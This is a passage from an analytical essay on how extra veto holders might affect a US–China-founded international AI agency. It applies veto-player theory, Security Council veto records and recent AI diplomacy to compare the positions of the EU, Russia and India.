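Wealth could also add a second dimension. *Understanding Geopolitical Alignments Through Covariate Augmented Spectral Clustering of Heterogeneous UNGA Voting* (2026) groups countries by both their votes and their economic characteristics, particularly GDP per person, instead of placing them on a scale. Two countries that vote alike could fall into different groups because one is much richer. They wouldn't necessarily disagree in an AI agency, but a rich country with large data centres and a poor one with none would have different things to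 lose from the same cap.

UN votes may also measure the wrong relationship. *Geopolitical Barriers to Globalization* (2025) compares distance on the UN scale with a measure built from political events between pairs of countries, and reports that the rank correlation between the two has averaged only 0.06 since the 1960s, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relation. Voting in the Assembly seems to show a state's position towards the world in general, and hardly anything about how it gets on with a particular neighbour or rival. Two states with nearly the same voting record could be enemies. If one of them had a veto on the AI council, it might judge a rule partly by how much the rule would help the other, and the single scale would not capture this.

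Even a perfect scale would leave a difficulty, because it would describe what governments disagree about, and the founders would be stuck on most of those disputes anyway. The council would therefore act mainly on issues where the two founders nearly agree, and on those issues most other states would be outside the narrow gap between them. The newcomer at (0, 3), for example, is exactly halfway between the founders on the cap, their only disagreement, yet it still removes 6 of the 8 steps by which they could have reduced secrecy.

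The defence is strongest for the compute cap, if better training methods eventually led both founders to want it tightened. A state between them on the main scale would probably want that too, so its veto would be little or no obstacle to them, provided the council voted on the cap separately from other issues.

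## Whether extra vetoes have blocked more in practice

One way to predict how often a real council would agree is to count its vetoes and suppose that each veto holder approves half of all proposals, independently of the others. Two veto holders would then both approve one proposal in four, three would all approve one in eight, and five would all approve one in thirty-two. By this count, vetoes for the European Union, Russia and India would stop seven of every eight changes that the United States and China had agreed on.

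The alternative is to locate the veto holders and estimate how likely a newcomer is to approve a proposal that the two founders already support. Under the absorption rule, this probability is 1 if the newcomer's ideal point is inside the founders' unanimity core. If instead each of three newcomers approves nine out of ten of the proposals that everyone before it has approved, the five would approve about 18 percent of all proposals (1/4 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). The founders alone would approve 25 percent, and five members deciding by independent coin flips would approve 3 percent.

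### What counting predicts for the Security Council

The UN Security Council has fifteen members. Five are permanent (the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France), and each of these can veto any resolution that isn't purely procedural. A resolution also needs nine votes in favour. *Squaring the circle?* (Hosli, Moody and colleagues, 2011) compares proposals for reforming the Council using a measure from the sociologist James Coleman, the share of all possible combinations of yes and no votes that would pass a motion. Fifteen members can vote in 32,768 ways, and 848 of these include a yes from all five permanent members and at least four others, so the share is 2.59 percent.

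The African Union has proposed six more permanent members with vetoes, along with some extra seats without them. This would cut the share to 0.05 percent. The vetoes account for the whole fall, because eleven veto holders voting by coin toss would all vote yes only once in 2,048 tries. A UN panel's 2004 plans for nine new seats without vetoes would have reduced the share by only 18.5 percent.

These figures aren't forecasts. Hosli and colleagues acknowledge that Council members rarely vote no, partly because they trade votes and seldom bring a motion that they expect to fail. The figures also leave out abstentions, which don't block anything in practice. Hosli and colleagues defend the coin toss as a way to judge the voting rule itself, since nobody knows what questions will come up or how they will divide the members. That is a reasonable defence for an agency meant to last for decades.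 But the coin toss assumes that extra vetoes block more, because each new one halves the chance of agreement whoever holds it.

Hosli and colleagues checked whether alliances would change their results, using the permanent members' votes in the UN General Assembly from 1946 to 2002. The share for the present Council fell only slightly, from 2.59 to 2.51 percent. Britain, France and the United States tended to vote together and against Russia and China, and the two effects nearly cancelled out. However, they published results of this check only for the Council's actual makeup and for proposals that add no vetoes.

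An effect that is small for the whole Council can also be large for a particular pair of countries. After 1990, the correlation between British and French votes in the Assembly was 0.92. If each country approves half of all motions, Britain approves 96 percent of those that France approves, so a British veto would add almost nothing to a French one. The correlation between the United States and China was −0.50, so under the same assumption China would approve only a quarter of the motions the United States approved, compared with half if their votes were unrelated.

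O'Neill (1996), in *Power and Satisfaction in the United Nations Security Council*, calculated members' voting power from the alliances that appeared in General Assembly votes after the Soviet Union broke up. He found that veto holders in outlying positions, such as China, had especially high power. He also pointed out that a state doesn't need a veto if a permanent member already reliably votes the way that state wants.

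This is much like the absorption rule from the newcomer's side. A veto that does the founders no harm would also give its holder no added influence over the substance of decisions. A government that still insisted on one might want the prestige and access to information that O'Neill counts among the benefits of a seat. It might also want protection in case its interests later diverged from the founders', and then the founders could not assume the veto would stay harmless.

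### Labour laws in Western Europe

The best-known test of whether distance between veto players matters comes from national lawmaking. *Veto Players and Law Production in Parliamentary Democracies* (Tsebelis 1999) treats the parties in government as the veto players in a parliamentary system. Tsebelis predicted that a government would pass fewer significant laws if it had more parties or if they were further apart. He also expected governments to pass more laws the longer they lasted and the more they differed from the previous government.

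He tested this on laws and decrees about working time and working conditions in fifteen West European countries between 1981 and 1991, using data from the political scientist Herbert Döring and his collaborators. A law counted as significant if it appeared in both an International Labour Organization database and an international encyclopaedia of labour law.

The distance between the parties in a government did predict how many significant laws it passed. According to Ganghof, the most divided governments passed about one labour law fewer on average than single-party governments. Tsebelis uses distance rather than the number of parties because only the two outermost parties matter on a single scale. The result therefore fits the absorption rule. But it comes from comparing different governments, whereas the founders of an AI council would want to know what happens to the same council when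 a member joins.

Ganghof reports that the result also depends on four exceptional governments, in Belgium, Sweden, Greece and the United Kingdom. Three of them lasted a very long time, so they had more time to pass laws. Without these four, the relationship is no longer statistically significant.

### Ganghof's objections

Ganghof's wider criticism is that veto player studies leave researchers too much freedom, starting with the decision about who has a veto. Tsebelis doesn't count opposition parties as veto players when a minority government is in power, even if the government needs their votes. Tsebelis assumes that a party accepts any policy it prefers to the status quo, however slightly, so a government that controls the agenda can get its way. Ganghof replies that an opposition party may refuse a small improvement because it expects voters to reward the government for getting things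 done.

He expresses this as a sacrifice ratio, which is the furthest a party will let a new policy be from its ideal point, divided by the distance from that point to the status quo. In Tsebelis's model the ratio is always 1, and in Ganghof's example one party has a ratio of about 0.6.

A ratio below 1 would let an absorbed newcomer block changes on an AI council. In the compute cap example, the newcomer's ideal cap of 25 is 4 powers of ten below the present cap of 29, so with a ratio of 0.6 it would accept only caps within 2.4 powers of ten of its ideal. The founders could agree to a cut from 29 to 28, but the newcomer would refuse it, while a deeper cut to 26 would pass. A government might behave this way if its voters disliked it approving a rule that Washington and Beijing had written.

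Researchers must also find out what each veto holder wants. Tsebelis mostly used experts' placements of parties on a general left–right scale, and these placements didn't change over time. Ganghof doubts that such scores capture what a party wants from a particular law. He thinks that if the test had failed, researchers would probably have blamed the scores and kept the theory, so the test's success can't confirm the theory.

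After the United States cut its tax rates in 1986, other rich countries followed. Hallerberg and Basinger found that countries with more than one veto player cut theirs by less. But even left-wing governments made cuts, and Ganghof argues that finance ministers had changed their minds about what lower rates would achieve. If so, the veto players within each country should have moved together, so their number should have stopped mattering. He gives the example of Australia, where the Senate could have vetoed the cuts.

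The remaining difficulty is that veto holders may differ in more than what they want. In a study of welfare states, Huber and colleagues added up constitutional obstacles to new laws on a seven-point index, so the seventh obstacle counted as much as the first. Under the absorption rule, the seventh would usually matter much less. Huber and colleagues also gave double weight to strong federalism and strong second chambers. Ganghof finds no clear theoretical reason for this weighting, which raised the scores of the United States and Switzerland, the two countries that best supported their argument.

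A defender of Tsebelis could answer that his theory predicts how much a government could change, and a government may not want to change anything. Governing parties that are far apart should pass few significant laws, while a single party may pass many or hardly any, depending on whether it likes the existing ones. A few governments that passed unusually many laws could then account for much of the pattern without discrediting the theory. This is a fair point, but it makes the theory harder to test, because a single-party government that passes no laws doesn't count against it.

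Other results are mixed. Ganghof grants that studies of Italian lawmaking, German spending and the budgets of rich countries all support Tsebelis's main propositions. *No Irish Need Apply?* (2010) tested the theory on significant domestic laws passed in Ireland between 1949 and 2000 and found that Irish parties and institutions conflicted with its basic tenets.

Michael Munger, who reviewed Tsebelis's 2002 book for the Independent Institute, recalls a far more extreme case from seventeenth-century Poland, where a single veto could end a session of parliament and void everything it had done. Munger notes that most people blame this for Poland's downfall, though he isn't sure that a weak government is the worst fate. When so many people hold a veto, some will almost certainly want something the others don't. With only three new veto holders, the chance of such a disagreement depends much more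 on who they are.

### Drafts that only Britain, France or China stopped

The Security Council resembles an AI council more closely than a coalition government does, because its veto holders are states and two of them were rival superpowers for most of its history. If the United States and the Soviet Union (later Russia) count as the founders, then Britain, France and China are the newcomers who hold the extra vetoes. Those vetoes made a difference only when one of the three blocked a draft that neither superpower had vetoed.

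The UK government's *Vetoed Draft Resolutions in the United Nations Security Council* (2015) counts a permanent member's no vote as a veto only if the draft otherwise had enough votes to pass. The UN's record, the Dag Hammarskjöld Library's *Security Council* veto list, contains twelve drafts that only Britain, France or China vetoed. It has no entries for 13 December 1955, when the Council voted on many applications to join the UN. SCProcedure's *Vetoes of draft resolutions and proposed amendments* (2025), a table on a website about the Council's procedure, covers that day and adds a thirteenth draft, on Mongolia's application, which China vetoed. The table below lists all thirteen.

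| Date | Subject | Vetoed by | For–against–abstaining | Superpower that abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 August 1947 | Indonesia | France | 7–2–2 | None |
| 13 December 1955 | Admission of Mongolia | China | 8–1–2 | United States |
| 30 October 1956 | Suez, first draft | Britain, France | 7–2–2 | None |
| 30 October 1956 | Suez, second draft | Britain, France | 7–2–2 | United States |
| 13 September 1963 | Southern Rhodesia | Britain | 8–1–2 | United States |
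| 10 November 1970 | Southern Rhodesia | Britain | 12–1–2 | United States |
| 30 December 1971 | Southern Rhodesia | Britain | 9–1–5 | United States |
| 4 February 1972 | Southern Rhodesia | Britain | 9–1–5 | United States |
| 25 August 1972 | Admission of Bangladesh | China | 11–1–3 | None |
| 29 September 1972 | Southern Rhodesia | Britain | 10–1–4 | United States |
| 6 February 1976 | Comoros | France | 11–1–3 | United States |
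| 10 January 1997 | Guatemala | China | 14–1–0 | None |
| 25 February 1999 | Macedonia | China | 13–1–1 | Russia |

SCProcedure lists the United States as abstaining on the first Suez draft too, but this is almost certainly a mistake, since the draft was American.

By September 2025, permanent members had vetoed 264 proposals, so these thirteen are about 5 percent. Britain, France and China had together cast 69 vetoes. In 54 of those cases, the United States or Russia vetoed the same proposal, so the extra veto was redundant.

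Thirteen blocked drafts are also few compared with the number of resolutions the Council has passed. It numbers its resolutions in sequence and had reached 1539 by 2004, after all thirteen drafts had been blocked. Britain, France and China therefore blocked fewer than one in a hundred of the measures that had enough votes to pass and that neither superpower vetoed, compared with the seven in eight they would have blocked if each had decided by coin toss.

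That comparison makes the absorption rule look better than it is, because many resolutions are routine and members rarely bring a draft to a vote unless they expect it to pass. But the thirteen drafts may overstate the effect of the extra vetoes, because both superpowers voted for only four of them: Indonesia, the first Suez draft, Bangladesh and Guatemala. One superpower abstained on each of the other nine, so it is unclear whether it wanted the draft to pass.

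### Suez

In July 1956, President Nasser of Egypt nationalised the company that ran the Suez Canal, in which the British government and French investors held most of the shares. Britain and France took the dispute to the Security Council. On 13 October, the Soviet Union vetoed part of their proposal. Only Yugoslavia joined it in voting against, and the other nine members, including the United States, voted in favour. Anyone estimating ideal points from that vote would have put Britain and France next to the United States.

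Britain and France then secretly agreed with Israel that it would attack Egypt, giving them a pretext to intervene and separate the two armies. Israel invaded on 29 October. The next day, Britain and France demanded that both sides pull back from the canal, and threatened to send troops if they didn't.

Meanwhile, the United States had asked the Council to call on Israel to withdraw and on all UN members to refrain from using force in the area. Seven of the eleven members, including the Soviet Union, voted for the American draft. Britain and France vetoed it, Britain for the first time. Later that day, the Soviet Union proposed a shorter, similar draft. The United States abstained, and Britain and France vetoed that one too.

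The vetoes delayed the UN only briefly. On 31 October, the Council called an emergency session of the General Assembly, a procedural step that no member can veto. The Assembly called for a ceasefire on 2 November. British and French troops landed in Egypt anyway, but stopped fighting on 6 November and had left by the end of December, largely because of financial pressure from the United States.

In less than three weeks, Britain and France went from voting with the United States on the canal to opposing both superpowers. They were still close to the United States on most East-West questions, but they cared far more about the canal and were willing to go to war over it. A single scale of Cold War positions would not have shown this difference.

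The UN could respond quickly only because it had a way around the veto. The MIRI draft offers a more limited one through the Director-General's thirty-day emergency changes.

### Rhodesia, Guatemala and Macedonia

Southern Rhodesia was a British colony under white minority rule, and in 1965 its government declared independence without Britain's consent. Britain alone vetoed five draft Security Council resolutions on Southern Rhodesia between 1963 and 1972. The Soviet Union voted for all five, and the United States abstained each time.

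The American abstentions are hard to interpret because a government that opposes a draft can abstain when it knows an ally will veto it. The United States evidently held views close to Britain's on Southern Rhodesia. It cast its first veto ever in March 1970, on a draft about Southern Rhodesia that Britain also vetoed, and the two vetoed another in May 1973. If Britain had lacked a veto, the United States might have voted against some of the five drafts itself.

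China's vetoes on Guatemala and Macedonia had little to do with the missions the Council was voting on. Guatemala's long civil war ended in December 1996, and a draft resolution would have sent UN observers to check the ceasefire. All fourteen other members voted in favour, but China vetoed it on 10 January 1997. Guatemala had diplomatic relations with Taiwan, which Beijing considers part of China, and had invited Taiwanese representatives to the signing of the peace agreement. China allowed the mission ten days later, after talks with Guatemala.

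A UN force had been stationed along Macedonia's border to keep the wars in the former Yugoslavia from spreading. China vetoed its renewal in February 1999, a few weeks after Macedonia recognised Taiwan. China's official reason was that Macedonia no longer needed the force, which then had to leave. A month after the veto, NATO began bombing neighbouring Yugoslavia.

These vetoes look like cases of linkage, and no estimate of China's views on peacekeeping would have predicted them. China's other two vetoes also had specific causes. In 1955, the government in Taiwan, which held China's seat until 1971, vetoed Mongolia's membership because it claimed Mongolia as Chinese territory. In 1972, Beijing kept out Bangladesh, which had just broken away from China's ally Pakistan.

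The nine drafts that Britain or France stopped all concerned colonies, former colonies or the Suez Canal. The extra vetoes therefore mattered mainly where the holder had a special stake. Something similar might happen on an AI council if a member that agreed with the founders about compute caps objected to one inspection rule because it affected its military laboratories.

### When the first two are the United States and China

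An AI council's founders would be the United States and China, and the Security Council's record looks quite different for that pair. Since Beijing took over China's seat in late 1971, Moscow has vetoed 35 proposals that neither the United States nor China vetoed, by a count of SCProcedure's entries. British and French vetoes add four more, three on Southern Rhodesia and one on the Comoros.

China abstained on 22 of the 35 drafts and did not take part in the vote on another two. Some of these abstentions may have been like the American ones on Southern Rhodesia, with China content to let Russia do the blocking. But the United States and China both voted for ten of the drafts. Three were about the 1971 war between India and Pakistan. The others were about Vietnam's invasion of Cambodia, the fighting between China and Vietnam, the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, Lebanon, Cyprus (twice) and,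 in November 2024, Sudan.

The number of veto holders cannot explain the difference between the two pairs, because it predicts the same effect whichever two members come first. In the Council's record, the effect depends on what the remaining members want. Britain, France and China rarely disagreed with both superpowers, but Russia has often wanted to block resolutions that neither the United States nor China was prepared to veto.

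On several of the ten drafts, Russia was protecting itself or an ally, so its vetoes also reflected its own stakes. The vetoes are evidence of its positions on wars and borders, and don't show whether it would be as far from the United States and China on AI.

### Vetoes that nobody cast

Britain and France both cast their most recent vetoes on 23 December 1989, when they joined the United States in blocking a draft on the American invasion of Panama. Britain last stopped a draft without American help in September 1972, and France in February 1976. As of September 2025, neither had used its veto for more than 35 years, though a veto can have an effect even if nobody casts it. One reason they haven't used it may be that they have rarely disagreed with each other, judging by their General Assembly votes since 1990.

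The law journal article *United Nations Security Council Permanent Membership and the Veto Problem* (2020) describes threatened vetoes as more common than actual ones. Hosli and colleagues call this the hidden veto, a phrase from the researcher Céline Nahory. Permanent members warn the others in private, and the sponsors then weaken a draft or withdraw it. Other members may not raise a subject if they expect such a warning. The thirteen drafts are therefore a minimum for what the extra vetoes have prevented.

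In 2004, for example, fifteen years after Britain's last formal veto, Britain and Russia objected to a French draft resolution on protecting children in armed conflict. The draft drew on a report by the UN Secretary-General that listed Northern Ireland and Chechnya among the affected places, which the UN would then have monitored. In closed talks, the members changed "armed conflicts" to "situations of concern". The Council then adopted the text unanimously as Resolution 1539, so the official record shows no opposition.

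In Tsebelis's model, well-informed members would never need to cast a veto. In the compute cap example, founders who knew that the newcomer at 28 would refuse any cap below 27 would propose one just above 27, and the newcomer would vote for it. The council would record a unanimous vote, even though the veto had kept the founders from getting the stricter caps they wanted.

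## How the United States, China and the three candidates have voted and signed on AI

Whether the founders would absorb a European, Russian or Indian veto depends first on what the founders want, because their ideal points are the two ends of the unanimity core. Both have taken positions on five questions an AI agency would have to settle: whether an international body should set binding limits, how far inspectors may go, what part the UN should play, who may have advanced chips, and how armed forces may use AI.

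### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

American and Chinese officials tried to reach an understanding on AI in Geneva in 2024. The Americans wanted to discuss the risks of how AI is used, while the Chinese wanted an end to American restrictions on chip sales, according to *Шанхайская симфония* ("Shanghai Symphony"), a report in the Russian newspaper Kommersant. But the two governments agreed that AI should not decide to use nuclear weapons without human control. The talks then lapsed until Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to resume them in May 2026.

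At their Washington summit in September, the presidents set up a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", named after the Trump administration's preferred term for AI, and a channel for warning each other about serious incidents. Berkowitz (2026) notes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it wasn't clear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other. On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two governments to exchange their best methods of testing advanced models before release. He added that their interests would not always coincide, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

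Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for closer coordination to guard against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control, according to the official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). The next day, Bessent said the presidents had agreed that no major military operation should start without human involvement, as reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Xinhua mentions no agreement on military use, so it is uncertain whether Beijing regards the point as settled.

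These agreements cover warnings, testing methods and a principle about human control. They don't limit anyone's use of computing power or let either country inspect the other's data centres.

### Binding limits

The United States doesn't impose on its own companies the kind of duty an international agency would enforce. In June 2026, Trump signed an executive order that created a classified process for deciding which models count as frontier models. The order also created a voluntary scheme under which developers give the federal government access for up to 30 days before release. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) notes that the order expressly rules out any mandatory licensing or permits. In September, Trump said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

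China wants an international AI organisation and has founded one. On 16 July 2026, representatives of 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, describes WAICO's aim as promoting cooperation and global governance so that AI develops in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction". The Russian government's summary, in Interfax's *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в сфере ИИ* (2026), lists more concrete functions, which are aligning technical standards, helping systems work together and encouraging open-source development. These functions could make AI easier to share, but they wouldn't allow WAICO to stop a training run.

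The two founders have close positions on binding limits. China is more willing to build institutions, but neither government has backed one with the power to set a compute cap. A third government with a definite view of its own is therefore likely to fall outside the core.

The European Union appears to be such a case. On 21 September 2026, the leaders of Finland and Norway published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), which calls for mandatory testing before companies deploy frontier models and for independent evaluators with enough access to assess the risks. It also asks UN member states to explore an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross capability thresholds. Ursula von der Leyen signed it as President of the European Commission, the EU's executive. The United States, China,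 Russia and India had not signed it at its launch.

Even this falls some way short of the agency in the MIRI draft. The proposed institution could call a meeting about a dangerous model, but the text doesn't mention any power to forbid the model. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) adds that the statement isn't binding and doesn't set up an agency or specify the thresholds. Five days earlier, von der Leyen had told EU lawmakers that she would invite the main AI companies to discuss how to support "ongoing industry efforts to pace the frontier", a phrase quoted in The News International's *EU steps up AI safety push with frontier labs talks* (2026). That sounds more like help for voluntary restraint than a demand for limits, though she has still asked for more than either founder has.

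She also didn't sign for all 27 member states. The leaders of eight of them, including Germany and Spain, signed, but France's did not. In November, President Emmanuel Macron hosted a meeting that produced a different text, the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. Six countries signed it, three of them EU members (France, Finland and the Netherlands). Ten AI companies also signed, promising shutdown mechanisms and outside testing. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the text has no shared limits on risk. Bessent took part in the discussions, but neither the United States nor China signed.

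The closest Russia has come to a commitment is joining WAICO as a founding member. That suggests it shares China's preference for an organisation that cannot restrict anyone, though it may have joined for other reasons. India has signed neither the European statement nor the Chinese agreement, so its position is unclear from these texts.

### Inspection

The American order shows how sensitive inspection would be. The process for designating frontier models is classified, and the lead agencies include the National Security Agency. The civilian standards institute, which has the longest record of testing agreements with AI companies, is only consulted. The government lets its own security agencies examine a model for a month, and only if the developer agrees. It would have to change a great deal before it let Chinese inspectors into an American data centre, as the MIRI draft requires.

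In July, a Chinese state research academy launched an initiative inviting organisations worldwide to pool their methods and resources for evaluating AI models, according to Tanner and colleagues. This complements the exchange of testing practices that Bessent described, and both would let each side learn how the other tests its models without seeing the models themselves.

The statement von der Leyen signed is more demanding. It calls for "verification", which normally means checking that somebody has kept a promise, and for evaluators to have sufficient access to the models. The European Commission seems to want more intrusion here than either founder. But its signature doesn't settle who the evaluators would work for, or whether a European government would let foreign officials into a military laboratory.

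Russia's and India's votes and signatures don't directly address inspection. Anna Sytnik, a member of the BRICS–Russia expert council, told Kommersant that Russia should keep its technological autonomy even inside WAICO. A government that followed her advice would probably be wary of foreign inspectors, but her advice isn't Russian policy.

### The role of the UN

In July 2026, the UN held the first session of its Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva, a meeting open to all 193 member states. The United States took part at working level. A senior adviser from the White House science office spoke about AI adoption, economic growth and liberty. The EU's representative asked for a credible, independent scientific baseline and warned against a race to the bottom. Tanner and colleagues describe both statements. They also report that the co-chairs of the UN's new scientific panel on AI declined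 to make policy recommendations because they thought doing so would politicise the evidence.

The United States has put more effort into agreements with chosen partners. In June, it and 34 other countries signed a joint statement on AI that favours growth. In February 2025, it refused to sign the declaration of the Paris AI summit, which China, India and the EU signed.

China speaks of the UN more warmly. The WAICO agreement commits the organisation to the purposes of the UN Charter, and Secretary-General António Guterres attended the signing. Клерк.ру's *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ* (2026), a report on a Russian business website, describes the UN as the organisation's central platform. It says the agreement takes effect on 26 November 2026, by which time 38 states had signed. But the headquarters are in Shanghai, and the Chinese government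 holds the treaty documents. China seems to want an organisation that the UN supports but does not control.

The EU's position is closer to China's than to the United States', and it may go further than China's. In the statement she signed, von der Leyen asked UN member states to consider creating a body with verification powers, whereas China set up its organisation alongside the UN.

Russia's position is also close to China's. Vladimir Putin endorsed the plan for WAICO in February 2026, five months before the signing. Sytnik explains that Moscow values WAICO as a counterweight to Western "club" arrangements and as a way to be present when others write the rules. But she worries that it might promote one country's technology, and she would keep the UN and BRICS, a group of large emerging economies, as the main forums. Russia may therefore not want exactly what China wants, even though it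 is a founding member.

India's position is harder to determine. Kommersant attributes its absence from WAICO to its difficult relations with China. India belongs to the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation along with China, Russia and Pakistan, but it is not among the nine states named in the organisation's declaration on AI, which Geopolitechs' *AI in Council of Heads of State of the Shanghai Cooperation Organization* reproduces. Yet India hosted the AI Impact Summit in February 2026, and within days 91 countries and international organisations had endorsed the resulting New Delhi Declaration, according to Lokmat Times' *New Delhi declaration on AI Impact signatories reach 91* (2026). Because so many governments accepted the declaration, it is a poor guide to how their positions differ.

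In the consultations before the Geneva meeting, only governments ranked building countries' capacity first. Most other groups, such as researchers and campaigners, put safety first. This looks like a new form of the old North–South question, and China's organisation is designed to appeal to governments that feel left behind.

### Chips and technology

The founders are far apart on chips. The most advanced Nvidia chip China may buy under licence is the H200, which Bessent calls second-tier. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department also restricted Chinese access to advanced chips in overseas data centres, where Chinese companies can rent computing power. China's foreign and commerce ministries both objected, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026).

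The UN scientific panel estimates that the United States has about 75 percent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15 percent. All other countries, including the three candidates, share the remaining 10 percent or so.

The EU is probably between the United States and China, but closer to the United States. In June 2026, it joined Pax Silica, an American-led initiative to secure supply chains for semiconductors, AI and rare earths, though the initiative's declaration isn't binding. But the statement von der Leyen signed in September calls for governments to strengthen oversight without widening the gap between countries in access to the benefits of AI, which is closer to what China says it wants.

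Russia's position is close to China's and perhaps goes further. WAICO's promise of wider access suits Russia, which has little access to American chips. Deputy Prime Minister Dmitry Grigorenko said membership would help Russia promote its AI systems abroad, and stressed that Russia is one of the few countries with its own large language models. Russia wants access to foreign technology without depending on China for it. India, like most countries other than the United States and China, also wants wider access, but its absence from WAICO may be due more to its quarrel with China than to any view on chips.

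### Military use

The voting record is most useful on military AI, though it does not place states neatly on a single scale. In autumn 2025, the UN General Assembly's First Committee, its disarmament committee, voted on a draft resolution about AI in nuclear command systems. The draft demanded that humans keep control and oversight until nuclear weapons are abolished. The vote was 118 in favour and 9 against, with 44 abstentions. Six of the nine nuclear-armed states voted against it: the United States, Russia, France, Britain, Israel and North Korea. China and India did not vote against it.

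In its vote, the United States seems to have objected more to the Assembly demanding human control, or to some of the wording, than to the principle. It had accepted that principle for nuclear weapons in its dealings with China in 2024, and by Bessent's account it accepted a broader version in 2026.

A large majority of states has backed UN resolutions on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human control. The First Committee approved one by 161 votes to 3, with 13 abstentions, in November 2024 (Stop Killer Robots, *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly*, 2024), and another by 156 to 5, with 8 abstentions, the following year (Stop Killer Robots, *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*, 2025). The full Assembly adopted the 2025 resolution a few weeks later by 164 to 6, with 7 abstentions (UN General Assembly, *Lethal autonomous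 weapons systems*, 2025, catalogue entry). Opposition rose from three votes in the 2024 committee to six in the 2025 Assembly but remained very small.

Such majorities matter little where one state can block a decision. The 128 countries in the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons act by consensus. When they met in Geneva in November 2026 to decide whether to negotiate binding rules on autonomous weapons, nearly a hundred wanted a treaty. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed binding commitments, and the conference agreed only to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, without settling whether it would be binding. Russia also raised procedural objections that forced the cancellation of several formal meetings, according to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026).

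This nearly fits the absorption rule. Since the United States opposed binding rules, Russia's refusal probably did not change the result. But the conference lost time to the cancelled meetings, and the model does not account for a veto holder that can slow the discussion as well as block the outcome.

The EU has no single position on military AI. France was the only member state to vote with the United States and Russia against the resolution on nuclear command. Austria, Belgium and Ireland were among the seven countries that proposed the Geneva negotiations (CNA, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, 2026). An EU representative on an AI council would have to settle this disagreement before voting.

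### The record in two tables

The table below lists the actions that most clearly separate the five. It includes the Council of Europe's legally binding treaty on AI and human rights, which the United States and the EU signed in 2024. According to the newsletter article *Western Powers Sign AI Treaty*, China, Russia and India took no part in it.

| Act | United States | China | European Union | Russia | India |
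|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe AI treaty, 2024 | Signed | Took no part | Signed | Took no part | Took no part |
| First Committee vote on AI in nuclear command, 2025 | Against | Not against | Only France against | Against | Not against |
| Founding of WAICO, July 2026 | Not a founder | Founder | Not a founder | Founder | Not a founder |
| Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, September 2026 | Not a signatory | Not a signatory | Commission President and eight national governments signed | Not a signatory | Not a signatory |
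| Paris Call, November 2026 | Not a signatory | Not a signatory | France, Finland and the Netherlands signed | Not a signatory | Not a signatory |

The EU has no vote in the General Assembly, so its entry there depends on its member states. The next table gives a judgement of where each candidate stands on the five issues. "Unknown" means the acts above don't settle the candidate's position.

| Issue | The founders | European Union | Russia | India |
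|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binding limits | Close together, neither in favour | Beyond China, on the stricter side | Probably between, near China | Unknown |
| Inspection | Close together, exchanging methods only | Beyond both, on the stricter side | Unknown | Unknown |
| Role of the UN | China wants more of it than the United States | Near China, perhaps beyond | Near China | Unknown |
| Chips and technology | Far apart | Between, nearer the United States | Near China, perhaps beyond | Unknown |
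| Military use | Partly agreed on human control | Divided | Near the United States, perhaps beyond | Unknown |

No candidate clearly falls between the founders on every issue. The EU comes closest to doing so on chips, where the founders are far apart, and is furthest outside their range on inspection and binding limits, where they are close together.

Russia is close to China on what kind of organisation to have and close to the United States on military AI. Suppose the council decides these two issues, with the United States at (−2, −2) and China at (2, 2). If Russia sided fully with China on the first issue and with the United States on the second, it would be at (2, −2). It would be within the founders' range on each issue separately, but about 2.8 steps from the line between them, which is half the distance between the founders. The founders would therefore not absorb its veto if the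 council voted on whole packages.

### How much a vote can show

These placements are weaker evidence than they may appear in the tables. A vote on a resolution shows only which of two options a government prefers. Suppose having no international rule, as now, is 0 on the scale, and a draft resolution would set a rule at 10. A government that votes on the merits will vote yes if it wants anything above 5. Governments that want 6 and 30 would both vote yes, though the first might be between the founders and the second far outside them. The votes against the resolution on nuclear command also don't show whether Russia or the United States wants the looser rule.

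A vote on a whole text can also conceal disagreements about its parts. In the 2025 session, the Assembly voted separately on several paragraphs of one disarmament resolution. In four of these votes, between 132 and 152 states voted in favour and no more than 17 abstained, yet 26 abstained on the resolution as a whole, according to figures from Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament organisation. An AI council would also vote on paragraphs, and a member could support a rule's purpose but not its inspection clause.

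Signatures have a further weakness, because a government can sign texts that align it with different powers. Kazakhstan's president signed the Call for Control, its deputy prime minister signed the WAICO agreement, and the country joined Pax Silica in the same summer. If joining these texts measured closeness to Europe, China and the United States respectively, Kazakhstan would be close to all three. It probably wanted good relations with everyone, and none of the texts limited what it could do.

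The same goes for refusing to sign. France did not sign the Call for Control in September, but it sponsored a rather similar text seven weeks later. India seems to have stayed out of WAICO because of its relations with Beijing. It could still vote for a compute cap that China proposed, or against one that it would have accepted from another proposer.

The biggest difference between these acts and a vote in a working agency is how much a country gives up. A binding compute cap would mainly restrict the two countries with nine-tenths of the largest machines, so a European leader gives up little by calling for control of frontier models. The same leader might want a looser rule once it applied to a European company's next training run. None of the texts specifies a number of operations, a size of chip cluster or a right of entry, which the council would have to vote on.

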